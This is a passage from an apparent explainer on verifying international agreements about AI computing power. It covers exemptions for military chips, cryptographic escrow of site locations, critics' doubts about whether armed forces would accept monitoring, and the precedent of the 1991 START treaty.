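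The last option is to exempt some military systems. Harack and colleagues suggest a limited number of exempt sites or workloads, which the parties could reduce over time. The size of the limit matters, because ten exempt containers with 72 chips each would be a minor gap, but a thousand would hold 72,000 chips. Requests for exemptions would also show the Verifier roughly how much of its rival's computing is military. A state could also run military work on civilian chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that monitoring all civilian chips could help rule this out. They add that many states may consider such monitoring unnecessary, because they trust their intelligence services to identify all the relevant military facilities.

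An exempt site does not have to stay secret forever. In a cryptographic escrow, the Prover commits to the positions of its sites now and reveals them later, after it has moved the hardware. The Verifier could then compare the positions with old satellite pictures. This commitment, like those to sensor readings, must include a long random value so that the Verifier cannot guess its content. Harack and colleagues warn that an escrow could contain false information, which might go unnoticed as long as the Prover reveals nothing.

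### Doubts about monitoring military computing

Some critics doubt that armed forces would accept any of these arrangements. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligent AI until 2040. The plan calls for declarations and monitoring equipment that cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Friedman objects that under any such system each side must still trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence, and that monitoring cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement once technology or the balance of power has changed.

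Harack and colleagues share part of this pessimism. They expect that five years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable, but that the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be "limited", because an enemy could use almost any detail of a weapon's design against it. They also expect militaries to tolerate only very coarse information about where their chips are. They cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

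The START treaty of 1991, by contrast, required the United States and the Soviet Union to broadcast measurements from their missiles during test flights and not to deny the other side access to them. Armed forces can evidently give a rival sensitive technical data when they get the same in return. But those tests took place in peacetime, and the broadcasts did not help anyone find missiles on alert. A container's readings might reveal its location, so its owner has more to lose.

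Aarne and Petrie note that a state could stop the verification of its military systems at any moment, but they think the arrangement could still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind when the other stops. The freedom to stop might make a hidden container easier to accept, because a Prover that suspected a leak could cut the connection and move the container. It would then have to bring the container in for inspection, or its rival would disconnect its containers too.
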